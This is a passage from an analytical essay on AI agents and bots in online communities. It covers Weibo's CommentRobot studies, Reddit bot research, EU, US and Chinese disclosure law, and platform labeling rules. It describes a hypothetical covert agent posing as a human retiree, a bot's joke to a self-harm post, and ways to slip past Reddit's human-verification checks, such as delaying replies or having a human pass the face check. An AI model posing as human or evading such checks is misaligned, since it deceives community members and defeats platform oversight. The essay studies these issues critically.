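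Meta's rules for the chatbot seemed reasonable. A group's administrators could turn it off, and it would answer if somebody tagged it or if a question got no response within an hour (AIhub, 2024). The last rule resembles the handbook's advice that staff should answer questions when nobody else will. An hour is very short for a group of parents, who may not look at Facebook until the children are in bed, but a longer wait wouldn't have solved the problem, because the question called for experience that a program doesn't have. The chatbot could instead have linked to an earlier discussion of the same schools or reminded members that a parent was still waiting.

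A researcher who studies online communities writes on AIhub that uninvited chatbots in Facebook groups are dystopian because such communities are for people. That seems right for the parents' group, where a wrong answer also does more harm than no answer. Someone might choose a school because a chatbot falsely claimed to have a child there. On the camera forum, a correct and clearly labeled answer about a sticky shutter may be better than none.

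Meta still has AI-generated characters, but it has tried to make them easier to recognize. *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August that Instagram had changed its tags to show users when they were dealing with an AI character. In September Meta launched Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) presents as a private personal agent that helps people with their goals and suggests ideas. An agent that works privately for one person doesn't need to pass as a fellow member, so it avoids most of these problems unless its owner lets it post.

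### Weibo's CommentRobot

CommentRobot, a language-model chatbot owned by the large Chinese microblogging platform Weibo, comments on strangers' posts under its own name. Even so, Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI 'Comment Robot' to boost engagement* reports that when it appeared in December 2023, some users were puzzled that a verified account with many followers had commented on their posts, until local media revealed what it was.

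On January 24, 2024, Weibo used the account to apologize for offending and confusing people, and explained that it hoped the bot would encourage ordinary users to produce more content. Weibo also had a commercial reason, since its advertising income was growing more slowly than that of video platforms, a gap Global Voices attributes largely to lower engagement.

The best study of CommentRobot is Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov's *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (2025), which examined what happened when the bot commented on someone's post for the first time. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), the study analyzed over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024. Posts with a comment from the bot received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Much of the extra discussion was among people who had joined in, rather than with the bot.

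The posts the bot chose might have been more interesting to begin with. Gao and colleagues used statistical methods meant to correct for this, and backed them up with an experiment on 348 active Weibo users. Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025) explains that they randomly assigned posts to receive no comment, a human comment or a bot comment. Posts with either kind of comment got more engagement than posts with none, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. With a sample that small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a visible bot seems to have prompted engagement about as well as a person did, which is encouraging for open seeding.

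The bot didn't achieve what Weibo wanted, however. People who received a comment from it did not post more overall. They mainly wrote more posts about the bot, so it may have changed what they wrote about, at the expense of other subjects, more than how much they wrote. Oda and colleagues' awards on Reddit also failed to make recipients write more. A little attention from a stranger doesn't seem to make quiet users more active, at least when the stranger is a program.

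The data also come from the bot's second month, when it was a novelty that people enjoyed showing to their friends. Gao and colleagues looked only at first encounters, so they didn't measure whether the tenth comment would have the same effect as the first.

#### What the robot wrote

The comments weren't always welcome. When one user wished everyone they loved health and happiness in the Year of the Dragon, the bot replied that this was rather unlikely but that it hoped so anyway. Another user posted as if from the grave, and the bot answered, "Good good good." Weibo admitted that the bot might produce offensive comments while it was learning, and changed its policy to limit the bot to commenting on its followers' posts. According to Global Voices, users complained that after they blocked the bot, it could still comment on their public posts without notifying them. Everyone else could therefore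 see comments that were hidden from the user who had blocked the bot.

Users who had received strange replies began submitting screenshots to an account called the Robert Victims Alliance (the bot's Chinese name can also be translated as "Comment Robert"). The account's name is partly a joke, and many members were fond of the bot. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,946 of these exchanges from 2024 in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* In many of them, people whose original post was sad or frustrated sounded more cheerful after the bot's reply. Other users sounded happy at first but angry after the reply.

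An automated toxicity detector gave the bot's comments low scores on average. When the researchers read the exchanges that had upset people, they found what they call covert toxicity, meaning harm disguised by humor or casual phrasing. In the worst example, an early version of the bot responded to a post about self-harm with a joke that suggested another way to do it. The detector flags insults and profanity, and this reply had neither. A moderator who checks an agent's posts with a similar tool could miss the most harmful ones.

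These exchanges can't show how often the bot was kind or cruel, because people chose which ones to submit and had little reason to screenshot a dull, pleasant comment. But they make Gao and colleagues' 23% increase harder to interpret, because replies like "this robot is horrible" and comforting words from friends both count as comments. Gao and colleagues found that relevant, attractive comments with social cues drew more engagement, so the increase probably wasn't all outrage.

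### Years of bots on Reddit

Gao and colleagues studied CommentRobot when it had been running for a few weeks. John Lalor, Hani Safadi and Nicholas Berente looked at a much longer period, using almost 70 million posts from Reddit communities where bots became more active between 2005 and 2019. These bots were scripted, and most were not designed to set an example. Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection* describes WikiTextBot, which answered any post containing a Wikipedia link with a summary of the page. The researchers call such bots "reflexive", and they call bots that enforce a community's rules, for instance by deleting posts, "supervisory".

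As reflexive bots became more active, people interacted with a wider variety of people but had fewer back-and-forth conversations. Lalor (2025) suggests in *Helper bots in online communities diminish human interaction* that bots help people find content and users they would otherwise have missed, but also interject where two people might have kept talking.

Whether this is a loss depends on the community. On the camera forum, it may be fine if a veteran helps a beginner who never replies but later helps somebody else. Help forums depend on this generalized reciprocity, in which people who receive help later help others. On a grief forum, people may come for a long exchange with one person who remembers what they wrote last week.

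By contrast, where supervisory bots were more active, the most connected members became less central. Lalor attributes this to the bots reducing the need for these members to coordinate with others to establish and enforce norms. This is the closest thing to field evidence for the worry that members lose practice in governing themselves. It isn't proof, because someone can have fewer connections and still know how to tell a rude member to stop. The change might even be an improvement if the central members were a clique or were exhausted.

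Both findings call for caution. A fast-growing community attracts strangers as well as bots, and strangers have fewer long conversations, so growth could produce a similar pattern without the bots causing it. The results have also changed between versions of the study. *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (Safadi, Lalor and Berente, 2021), a conference paper, reported that reflexive bots increased the depth of discourse, whereas accounts of the final study describe shallower exchanges. The two results may be compatible if "depth" in the earlier paper meant long threads, since a thread can be long even if each person posts only once. But this study alone is not enough to conclude that bots make conversation worse.

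### Who benefits from a busier site

Suppose a beginner and a veteran on the camera forum exchange six posts about a jammed shutter and end up arranging to swap lenses. A month later, the moderators add a talkative bot, and a similar question draws one post each from six people who have no further contact. The number of posts would be the same, and the number of participants would have tripled. To notice the loss, someone would have to ask whether the members had got to know one another.

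Activity mainly benefits whoever sells the advertising, although members also benefit when it gets them an answer. Better conduct benefits people who would otherwise put up with abuse, and they may be so few that their leaving barely affects traffic. A sense of belonging matters most to regulars and lonely people, who don't necessarily post more because of it. A platform can therefore succeed by its own measure without helping the members it claims to help.

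Gao's advice to platforms shows how these interests can diverge. Weibo aimed its bot mostly at less active users. Gao recommends commenting on active users' posts instead, because their peers respond more and total engagement rises faster. That is sound advice for a company that wants engagement, but the number of likes doesn't measure how much a reply helps the person who gets it. Someone with four followers whose posts nobody ever answers may gain more from one kind reply than a popular user gains from twenty. Or a robot's reply may only remind them that no human had answered.

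None of these cases provides good evidence that supplying activity made members treat one another better. To find out whether Forum Helper has made the camera forum friendlier, moderators would need to look beyond comments and likes. They could check, for example, whether beginners come back after their first question and whether members who meet in one thread talk again in another.

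## What laws and platform rules require to be disclosed

Marta, the AI agent that poses as a retired teacher on the camera forum, sells nothing and never mentions elections. Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has generally required providers of such agents to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In the United States, moderators who run Marta without making money from it probably break no law. Several large platforms expect accounts like this to be labeled, but they are unlikely to notice an unlabeled account that behaves politely.

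### The European duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the best indication of how authorities will apply it.

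The duty to disclose applies from Marta's first reply to a beginner, because a single exchange is enough to trigger it, even if the AI starts the exchange. An agent that only votes up kind posts may fall outside the rule, because the Commission requires an exchange with a "conversational or responsive character". A scripted bot that posts a set sentence may also fall outside it, since simple rule-based replies don't count as AI. Yet 300 of these voting agents or scripted bots could mislead members about the forum's norms as badly as Marta does.

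Providers needn't disclose an AI if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with one. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, and rules it out for systems whose public users include vulnerable people such as children. The exception doesn't cover Marta, because her moderators gave her a life story so that nobody would guess she was an AI. Another exception covers AI systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime, such as undercover agents.

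The Act's more important exclusion is for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation don't have to disclose which one they are talking to. A repeat of the Zurich experiment inside the EU might therefore comply with Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply. Moderators who ran identical accounts to improve their forum would violate the article. An ethics committee can at least stop a study, but forum members would be equally deceived in both cases.

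The Commission also says that a clause in the terms of service isn't enough, nor is an invisible watermark, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general notice that a website uses AI. So a pinned post telling members of the camera forum that some accounts are automated wouldn't be enough. In effect, readers must be able to recognize each agent, which Bovens calls token interference transparency.

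One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but everyone who meets the agent needs to see one. On a forum where new people arrive daily, a permanent label on the account is the practical way to do this. The agent must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. The Commission expects periodic reminders where people may be distressed or become attached, such as on a grief forum.

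The European Commission adds that AI agents must disclose on whose behalf they are acting. Forum Helper would therefore need a label such as "automated, run by the moderators". Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, so a court might reject the Commission's added requirement.

### Who has to comply

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the moderators built Marta themselves, they are probably providers, because the European Commission counts organizations that build a chatbot for their own use as providers. Being outside the EU doesn't exempt them if people in the EU foreseeably use what the system produces.

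The answer is less clear if the moderators rented a ready-made agent and told it to play Marta. The company that supplied it would be the provider, and would have had to design it to disclose that it was an AI wherever it was likely to interact with people. The moderators would be "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. If they bypassed the company's disclosure, it is uncertain whether anyone would have broken this rule, unless their changes were large enough to make them providers of a new system.

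The EU's AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines these broadly enough to include a realistic image of someone who could plausibly exist. Marta's profile picture, an AI-generated photograph of a retired teacher, might therefore need a label. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule doesn't cover Marta's advice about sticky shutters, but it might cover news summaries that an agent posts on a political forum.

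Individuals are exempt from these deployer duties when acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Volunteer moderators might qualify, though probably not if they regularly earn money from the forum. The platform that hosts Marta has no duty under Article 50 unless it also provides or deploys her. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people detect AI content.

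The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, did not delay the duty to disclose interactive AI. It only gave providers of existing generative systems until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output in a machine-readable form that forum members can't see.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If a small company with a turnover of €200,000 ran the camera forum, it would face a fine of at most €6,000. Anyone affected can complain to a national authority, so one member who found out about Marta could start a case.

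### Manipulation without serious harm

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI altogether. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide this ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques substantially distort people's behavior, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
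- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Marta meets the first condition and probably the second, since she gives false information about herself to influence people. The third is debatable. A member who starts thanking people because most of the forum seems to do so has relied on false evidence, but the Commission requires more than a minor influence. She clearly doesn't meet the fourth, because writing a thank-you note doesn't significantly harm anyone.

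The answer could change on a grief forum if a widower confided in Marta for a year, stopped seeing his friends because he had her to talk to, and became severely depressed. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behavior. The relevant factors include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it, and how vulnerable they are.

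The moderators' good intentions would not protect them if serious harm were likely, because the ban doesn't require intent to harm. A label wouldn't necessarily protect them either, although it would make deception less likely. Without serious harm, Marta is outside the ban, even though Susser and colleagues would say that she manipulates people who copy her. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Falling outside the ban is therefore weak evidence that a practice is ethical.

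### Sales, votes and companions in American law

California has restricted undisclosed bots since 2019. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity with the intent to deceive them about a message's content in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. People who clearly and conspicuously disclose the bot are not liable. Marta's moderators intend to mislead members about her identity, but not to sell them anything or influence their votes, so the law doesn't cover her. It might if she began recommending the shop that sponsors the forum.

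Legislators tried to close this gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes a bill that would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone, answer questions about it truthfully, and never pose as human. The bill would have covered Marta whatever her purpose. But the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that a committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, and it did not become law.

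The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices in commerce, as it did against Ashley Madison. It generally has to show that the practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices as consumers. It would therefore have a weak case against a volunteer forum that sells nothing.

The agency's 2024 rule on fake reviews also bans buying and selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers and likes from bots. The ban applies when buyers know or should know that the indicators are fake and use them to misrepresent their own influence or importance for a commercial purpose. An agent that votes up courteous posts creates fake likes, but the ban doesn't apply if nobody uses them for a commercial purpose. The rule's ban on fake reviews doesn't cover Marta unless she reviews products such as lenses.

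State legislators have since focused on commercial and companion chatbots. Maine requires disclosure when a chatbot used in trade could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, while Utah requires businesses to disclose a chatbot in consumer transactions if a customer clearly asks. Mithani (2025) reports in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* that, among much other AI legislation that year, California passed bills on companion chatbots. One requires a notice if users could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. New York requires companion services to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person.

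Legislators wrote the companion laws with apps in mind, but the more Marta behaves like a friend, the closer she comes to meeting their definitions. The laws probably don't cover an agent that answers one question about a shutter, but a court might decide that they cover Marta if she remembers that a member's wife is ill and asks after her every week.

China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, depend much less on purpose. They require visible labels on AI-generated text in services that simulate human writing or conversation, as well as hidden labels in the file data. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and, depending on the evidence, mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Under these rules, Marta's politeness would not exempt her posts from labeling, and the platform would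 share responsibility for labeling them. But members still couldn't learn from an "AI-generated" label who runs the account or why.

### Rules that platforms and communities set

Steve Huffman, who helped fill Reddit with invented users in 2005, announced new rules for bots on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Until then, Reddit had relied largely on custom. Oda and colleagues describe the "Bottiquette", user-written guidelines that encourage developers to put "bot" in an account's name, and say that individual subreddits did most of the policing.

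Under Reddit's new policy, permitted automated accounts carry an "[App]" label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), developers can register their bots to receive one, and the labels were due to appear on profiles from March 31. The label would suit Forum Helper, but Marta's moderators would not register her.

Reddit will also start asking suspicious accounts to prove that a human is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that this will happen only in "rare" cases, at first through methods such as face recognition on the user's own phone, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), one warning sign is how fast an account tries to write. Marta can avoid that sign by waiting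 ten minutes before answering. If Reddit challenged Marta's account, a moderator could pass the check with their own face and then let the agent keep posting, because the check shows that a person controls the account but not who writes its posts.

According to Slashdot, Reddit's own policies don't prohibit using AI to write posts, although communities such as r/changemyview have stricter rules. It makes sense to distinguish using AI to write a post from inventing the person behind it. Unlike Marta, who has no camera, someone who uses AI to translate a question about a shutter is still a person with a broken camera.

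The English-language Wikipedia requires more of bot operators than Reddit does. Operators must describe the bot's task publicly and get approval from a group of experienced volunteers, usually after a discussion and a short trial. The account must be identifiable as a bot, the operator must respond to concerns, and administrators can block the bot if it causes problems. The community can therefore refuse a bot before it starts, as supporters of the consent view want. This procedure suits a site where bots make thousands of similar edits, but a forum with 40 active members could use a single discussion thread instead.

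Mastodon and Bluesky let people label their own accounts as automated. Each Mastodon server's administrators can require the label, but the software can't force operators to use it honestly. X also labels "good bots" (Powered by AI, *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements*, 2026). Its label can name the account of the person responsible, so readers know whom to complain to.

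### How well platforms enforce their rules

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Latvia, regularly tests whether platforms remove fake activity. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test. Between September and November 2025, the researchers published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and paid €252 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 interactions, at about a quarter of a cent each.

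After four weeks, most of these interactions remained on six of the seven platforms. X was the exception, with 43% remaining, while Bluesky had removed none. The platforms did better at removing the accounts themselves. After five weeks, they had removed an average of 50.4%, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. The rates ranged from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte to 4% on TikTok.

Removing an account doesn't always remove its activity. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left about 70% of the fake interactions. Agents seed norms through their interactions, so if the camera forum banned Marta but kept her 2,000 patient replies and her votes, newcomers would keep learning from them. Moderators who remove a covert agent should therefore also correct the vote totals and label or delete its old posts.

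According to PPC Land, Facebook removed only 25% of reported fake accounts within five weeks, and X removed only 2.5%.

The test used cheap accounts that companies sell in bulk, so its figures don't show how long Marta would last. She would probably be harder to catch, since she is a single account with varied posts and nobody has a reason to report her. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found newer fake accounts using AI-generated text to blend into real conversations. Marta's forum moderators, who would normally remove such an account, also run her.

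Disclosure rules therefore work mainly on people who intend to obey them or who have a reputation to lose, including many well-meaning moderators, universities and large companies. A rule that does little against a foreign propaganda network might still lead one of them to rename its agent from "Marta" to "Forum Helper".

### What an adequate label would contain

On the camera forum, every post by Forum Helper could show this line beside the account's name: "Automated. Run by the moderators to encourage thanks and patience. Object here."

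The EU, China and Reddit all have rules aimed at the first of these. The European Commission interprets the AI Act as also covering the second, at least for AI agents. Of the rules described here, only Wikipedia's approval process reliably makes operators explain a bot's task and gives the community a way to refuse it. But to pass the publicity test, operators must be able to defend the bot's purpose.

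The link could lead to a page with details such as how many agents the moderators run, who pays for them, what instructions the agents follow and what they record about members. The page should also explain what happens to objections, for example that ten of them lead to a vote, because a complaint form that nobody answers would give only the appearance of consent.

A requirement like this could burden harmless bots such as haiku_robot, a playful Reddit account that Oda and colleagues mention. A hobbyist who writes such a bot might give up if she had to publish its instructions and organize votes. The label "automated" is enough for a bot that isn't meant to change how people behave, and the fuller label can be kept for bots that are. Operators would have to classify their own bots, and some would lie, but they could also lie by passing their bots off as human.

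Naming the operator can also expose volunteers to harassment, which Munger feared when he rebuked people for using slurs. A label can instead give a role, such as "the moderators", and a working contact address, while the platform keeps the legal name. Checks on suspicious accounts also burden humans. Someone who types fast or posts at odd hours may have to prove that she is a person, and she may not want to have her face scanned.

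Another objection is that nobody will read the labels. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see constantly. Labels can also become less informative as they spread. Suppose 60 of every 100 posts carry an "AI" label, 55 because members used AI to polish their own words and 5 because an agent wrote them. A reader who assumes a person is behind a labeled post will be right 92% of the time. A separate label for accounts that act on their own, like Reddit's, avoids this problem.

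Labels can help even members who ignore them. A member who reads the label can tell everyone else what Forum Helper is for, and forum software can use the label to hide automated accounts or leave their votes out of the totals.
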